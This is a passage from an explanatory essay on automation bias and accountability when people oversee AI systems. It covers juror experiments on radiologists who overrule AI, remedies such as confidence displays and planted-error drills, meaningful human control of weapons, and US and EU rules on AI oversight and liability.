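Bernstein thinks the verdicts are harsher because people believe AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". But the harsher verdicts are partly reasonable, because a radiologist who sees a correct warning knows more than one who doesn't, and has a better reason to look again.

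The effect of the error rates is harder to defend. If half of the program's alarms are false, the other half are real brain bleeds, and a 50% chance of a bleed is a good reason to examine the scan carefully. Participants seem to have treated the 50% false-alarm rate as a reason to ignore the alarm. A lawyer could exploit this by quoting the figure without explaining it.

The jurors were also more forgiving when the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment with 282 people, in which the AI again flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist again concluded that there was none. When the radiologist had looked only once, with the AI's result already on the screen, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had first read the scan alone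 and then again with the AI. Reading twice is evidence of care, although it also gave the radiologist a second chance to see the bleed. It takes up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

### Blamed for following and for refusing

A doctor who disagrees with a program does not know which of them is right. A jury may punish her for ignoring a correct warning, but she can't count on a mistaken program to excuse her if she follows it, since half of the participants still sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the brain bleed. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* imagined a colleague who trusted a machine's assessment of a patient who then committed suicide, and concluded, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Other psychiatrists worried about the consequences of disagreeing with such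 a tool.

Any hard decision exposes a doctor to blame if it turns out badly. The machine's advice adds a record of what she was told, which makes one of her options look worse afterwards. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, measured this with a story about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The doctor gave either the standard dose or a different one, and the hospital's AI had recommended either that dose or the other. American participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a seven-point scale:

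| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI's advice added 0.42 points to a doctor's rating with either dose, more than the 0.29 points for giving the standard dose. These differences are small on a seven-point scale. Still, the table suggests that jurors would be more likely to discourage doctors from rejecting unusual advice from AI than from following it. Lawyers had feared that malpractice law would have the opposite effect. German physicians, from whom German courts draw their expert witnesses, also rated rejecting standard advice from an AI as less reasonable (5.31) than accepting it (6.03).

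In these experiments, then, following the AI gives a doctor limited protection, while defying it when it is right makes things worse for her. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the follow-up experiment's researchers see several biases "incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI". However, the radiologists in these stories had all missed something, so the stories do not show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and whose patient then bled after taking unnecessary blood thinners.

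Whether a doctor was at fault depends on what she had reason to believe when she made the decision, as with the nurse who gives up a right answer. A jury can easily overlook this because it already knows whether the machine was right.

Fear of such a jury could lead a radiologist to accept flags she does not believe. Nobody measured whether this fear contributed to the fall in rejected flags from 30% to 12%, but it would have produced the same figures. She would have relied on the program more without trusting it more, and unnecessary treatment would have harmed patients.

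## Ways to correct trust and keep people answerable

Better information about a program's errors could help a radiologist who accepts its flags because she believes them. A radiologist who accepts them out of fear may already have that information, and she will probably change her behaviour only if the people who judge her change theirs. Researchers have run many experiments on ways to correct trust, but the remedies for lost responsibility are mostly proposals and laws, which have been tested much less.

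### Showing how sure the machine is

If a program shows its confidence in each answer, the nurse from the earlier example can follow it when its confidence is high and otherwise use her own judgement. Suppose its confidence is high for 80 patients in 100, and it is 99% accurate for them and 54% accurate for the other 20, or 90% overall. If the nurse is right about 80% of each group, she should defer to the program on the first group and decide for herself on the second. Together they would be right about 95 patients, compared with 90 if she always deferred. But patients who are hard for a program to assess are often hard for a nurse too. If she is right about only 60% of the second group, the total falls to 91.

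The display also has to show the system's confidence accurately. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated how often language models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

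Small changes in an AI system's wording can reduce overtrust. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

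A confidence display can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports an experiment in which people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence and stayed there after the AI was removed. A nurse needs an independent sense of how sure she is to decide when to overrule the program. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were right weakened the effect, but hospitals often cannot provide it.

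### Explanations that people can check

Explanations can make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones, though they are supposed to help people reject advice that rests on bad reasons. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports this effect in an experiment with 308 people. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Wischnewski and colleagues mention another experiment, in which people who saw more of a model's workings became worse at detecting and correcting its errors, possibly because they had too much to take in.

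Explanations seem to help when they make an AI's advice easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI's advice. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided but the explanation was easy to verify. We should expect this if people weigh the effort of checking against the loss it might prevent. Anyone can see when a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, but checking a fluent explanation of a rash may take as much expertise as diagnosing the rash.

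### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people think before they can defer to the machine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of this with 199 people, who chose which ingredient to replace to cut a meal's carbohydrates. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than simply adding explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. A hospital might therefore find that its staff dislike these designs and that the staff who most need them benefit least.

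People who commit to an answer may become too attached to it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not the AI was right. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Whether deciding first improves decisions depends on how accurate the machine is. If the nurse accepted the program's useful advice 10 percentage points less often, she would get 1.8 fewer answers right per 100 patients, while keeping her own right answers 10 points more often would add only 0.8. To help overall, deciding first would have to raise her resistance to bad advice by more than twice as many points as it lowered her acceptance of good advice. If an experiment reports only a fall in overreliance, readers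 can't tell whether decisions got better.

### Practising with failures

People who have never seen a machine fail may not know what failure looks like. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who experienced some of the aid's failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though still not thoroughly enough.

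Telling people about automation bias may reduce some errors but not others. In the experiment in which 144 students flew alone or in pairs, training about the bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This is probably because a student who remembers the warning can question an instruction, but nothing prompts her to remember it when the aid gives no instruction. The physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

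Practice could continue after training. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert, and a hospital could similarly give staff invented cases with wrong advice. Suppose a program gives wrong advice once in 1,000 cases and a nurse handles 20 cases a day, so she sees a real error about once every 50 working days. If her supervisor adds one invented case with bad advice each day, and tells her it was invented as soon as she responds, she will see about 50 planted errors for every real one.

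The supervisor would also learn whether her oversight works. If she catches 40 of the 50, her true detection rate is probably between two-thirds and nine-tenths. But the program will now seem to be right about 95% of the time instead of 99.9%, so she may start to reject good advice unless someone explains the difference.

### Having to justify a decision

Cummings cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), a flight-simulation experiment in which the researchers told some students in advance that they would have to justify their performance. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have the same benefit. An army that holds its targeting staff accountable for how many targets they process should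 therefore not expect this to make them more careful.

The result may not carry over to professionals. In an earlier experiment with 25 airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that making pilots accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but conscientiousness might explain both the feeling of accountability and the extra checking.

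The kind of accountability matters too. Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, concluded that people think most carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to well-informed people whose views they don't know and who care more about how they decided than about the result. A malpractice jury is nearly the opposite, because it knows the outcome and doctors can guess that it will punish them for defying a machine that was right. If colleagues regularly reviewed a random sample of decisions, including those that turned out well, that would come closer to what worked in the experiments.

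### Asking operators when they felt responsible

A review of decisions can show what an operator did but not whether she felt the decision was hers. The philosopher Kate Devitt (2022) proposes adding questions about this to the critical decision method, an interview technique that takes someone through a past decision step by step. The interviewer would ask how responsible the operator felt, how free she felt to apply her own considerations, and how capable she felt of making the decision. For each feeling, the interviewer would also ask at which points it was present, exactly when it disappeared, and what features of the process affected it.

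If a targeting officer says she felt responsible until the software ranked her list, and then felt she was only confirming it, designers would know which screen to change. If she says she felt responsible throughout but could not judge the intelligence, she needs training or better information, and a more emotive display would only distress her. Devitt wants operators to avoid both moral disengagement and an exaggerated sense of responsibility that can lead to moral injury.

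Devitt does not report testing the questions. The interviews also depend on memory, and an officer who fears punishment has a reason to say that the software took over. Holding the interviews during exercises, before anyone has been hurt, would reduce that problem. They could then help test Devitt's idea that operators may feel more responsible when they undertrust a machine and less responsible when they defer to it.

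She also proposes that AI could limit how much disturbing material operators see, or spread it across a team. This suggestion is harder to accept because, although it might protect operators' mental health, it could also create the distance that Cummings warns about. It seems safer to filter what operators see after an attack than what they see while deciding on one, but someone still has to look at the aftermath closely enough to learn from mistakes.

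### Meaningful human control

Feeling responsible is not enough if the operator has no real control. Campaigners and diplomats often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons, meaning control good enough that the people in charge can properly be held responsible for the outcome. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control.

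The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Soldiers' surrender is a reason not to attack them, so a weapon that cannot recognize surrender fails the condition. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects.

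Neither condition requires a person to operate the weapon directly. A commander could satisfy both by sending a well-understood weapon into an area where it responds properly to everything it is likely to meet. Giving someone a veto may not be enough to satisfy either condition. The Patriot computer that misclassified the British Tornado could not respond to the most important reason not to fire, that the aircraft was friendly, and its crew had not learned enough about the software to make up for this.

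The account leaves some hard questions open. A commander may want targets hit quickly while the law requires careful checks, so someone must decide whose reasons the system should track. It is also unclear how reliably the system must respond to those reasons, since no weapon or soldier does so every time. An institution could also try to satisfy the tracing condition by getting someone to sign a form, but a signature without understanding does not meet it and would only create another moral crumple zone.

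### Orders written in advance

Some machines act too quickly for anyone to intervene, and others do so little for so long that their supervisors stop paying attention. For these cases, Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that people make the decision in advance, when they can think it through. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

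A commander would write an "advance control directive" with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, setting out what an autonomous system may and may not do while nobody can direct it. They would run fast systems slowly in simulation, and slow ones quickly, so that people could follow each decision and adjust the limits. The system would then act within those limits, record what it did and report when it was back in contact.

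This kind of directive would have suited the Patriot deployment, where planners had months to consider how often friendly aircraft would fly past the batteries, while the crew had about a minute to decide. It also leaves a record of who accepted which risk. In medicine, a directive carries more weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with experts, and Devitt expects commanders to prepare theirs in the same way.

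But a patient accepts risks to herself, whereas a commander would be accepting them for other people who have not consented. Advance care directives can therefore show a commander how to decide carefully in advance, but following their example cannot make her decision legitimate. Patients sometimes fall ill in ways they did not foresee, but an enemy will deliberately create situations the commander did not foresee. Her directive would need to make the system stop when conditions no longer match the ones she considered, and stopping in the middle of an attack can itself be dangerous.

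Devitt argues that a commander can be responsible only if she has autonomy, and that one who is coerced or gives in to automation bias has abdicated her duty. These cases should be separated, because coercion can excuse her, while abdicating a duty is usually a fault. If she could have checked the machine and chose not to, she is still to blame.

### Certification before use

Cummings doubts that control at the moment of firing can ever be very meaningful. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she describes how American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots themselves had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi ones. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it.

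She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. A senior person would certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. Separately, the manufacturer and the armed force would have to prove that the weapon identifies and engages such targets significantly better than people do in similar circumstances, and that it can cope with unexpected events and hacking attempts. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, which would give manufacturers a reason to take the tests seriously.

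Cummings's two levels fail in different ways. A Tomahawk missile hits fixed, well-mapped targets more accurately than a pilot, so she thinks it already meets the second standard. But its accuracy doesn't help if someone has certified the wrong building, as the strike at Minab showed.

The second level is difficult for weapons that choose among moving targets. Cummings accepts that engineers do not know how to test machine-learning systems for every kind of error. Even if they did, a weapon that wrongly attacks once in 1,000 missions would have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 test missions without a mistake (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing that a weapon makes fewer errors than that would take thousands of realistic trials, and a software update could make the results out of date. Her demand for proof does not depend on her 2019 judgement, now old, that computer vision was too unreliable for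 such weapons.

### When oversight is a formality

Lawmakers have mostly preferred to require human oversight. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that requiring oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks the results, and that person then gets the blame.

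Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, then submit both to public review. This would be slow, and armed forces would resist publishing such evidence. But such evidence can be produced. The Swedish screening trial tested a program together with the radiologists who used it, and found that the combination detected more cancers. Testing whether a particular group of supervisors notices mistakes would take fewer resources with the planted errors described above.

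### The American directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version is current unless a newer one has replaced it. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, on 5 June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that.

The 2023 text sets fairly specific requirements beyond "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Its controls must show trained operators which actions they have to take and which the system will take. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before deployment.

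The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend an occupied base, ship or vehicle against objects in an urgent or massed attack. A missile battery that gives its operator ten seconds to veto would probably qualify. The directive covers only weapon systems, so software that just recommends targets may fall outside it. CSIS argues that the definition should include the software that selects targets.

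In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would go further. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the law would require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, methods for stopping an attack, and a register of failures and near misses. The near-miss records would be especially useful, because near misses are more common than disasters and people can report them before anyone is looking for someone to blame.

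Rules also need people to enforce them. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI use had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A congressional watchdog found that AI projects did not always follow the Pentagon's own guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The June order leaves accountability for military AI with the chain of command instead of outside regulators, according to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The people in that chain have real control, but they may also have to investigate themselves.

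### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act covers many healthcare systems but not military ones. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop it. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

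These requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that requiring awareness of automation bias is enough, because the bias also depends on a system's design and the conditions in which people use it. The experiments support them. A company could satisfy the wording of the requirement with a warning in the manual, even if a hospital gives its radiologists too little time to disagree with the system.

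The EU's new product liability directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. An injured patient has to show that the program was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

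The manufacturer also owes the victim full compensation even if someone else, such as a doctor, contributed to the injury. In the Florida case, Tesla's share of the compensation was only a third. If a European court found a similar car defective, it could make the manufacturer pay a bereaved family the full amount, and the company could then try to recover part of it from the driver. This rule helps victims and gives manufacturers a strong reason to prevent overtrust. It does not settle who deserves blame, and a program can make a mistake without being defective.

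### Fewer choices, more safety

All these rules assume that an overseer should be able to override the machine, but giving people fewer options can be safer. In the delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, the supervisors who could take only one action made the best decisions and felt the least responsible.

The air-defence operator's veto raises the same conflict. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 launches would hit a friendly aircraft, and she vetoes 20 of them. If she chose at random, she would usually save no friendly aircraft. If she were ten times better than chance, she would save two but let 18 real missiles through. Removing her veto might well save lives, but it would also remove the choice that made her responsible, so nobody could fairly blame her for the next friendly aircraft that was hit.

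Someone can still be responsible after an operator loses her veto. Whoever decided to remove it had more time and better evidence than she ever had, and could answer for that decision if it were recorded under their name, as it would be in an advance control directive. The worst arrangement is to keep a veto she cannot use well so that there is someone to blame.

But taking away people's choices also takes away their chance to refuse. The British drone crews who declined to fire near civilians knew something about the scene that their orders did not reflect. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of this kind of restriction in medicine. Software almost completely prevented some clinicians from prescribing two drugs that are dangerous together. Those clinicians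 dropped the order after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had to wait for drugs they needed.

A restriction therefore makes most sense where the person has no information that the machine lacks, or no time to use it. Where she does have such information, she needs a way to override the machine that is quick enough to use when a patient is waiting.
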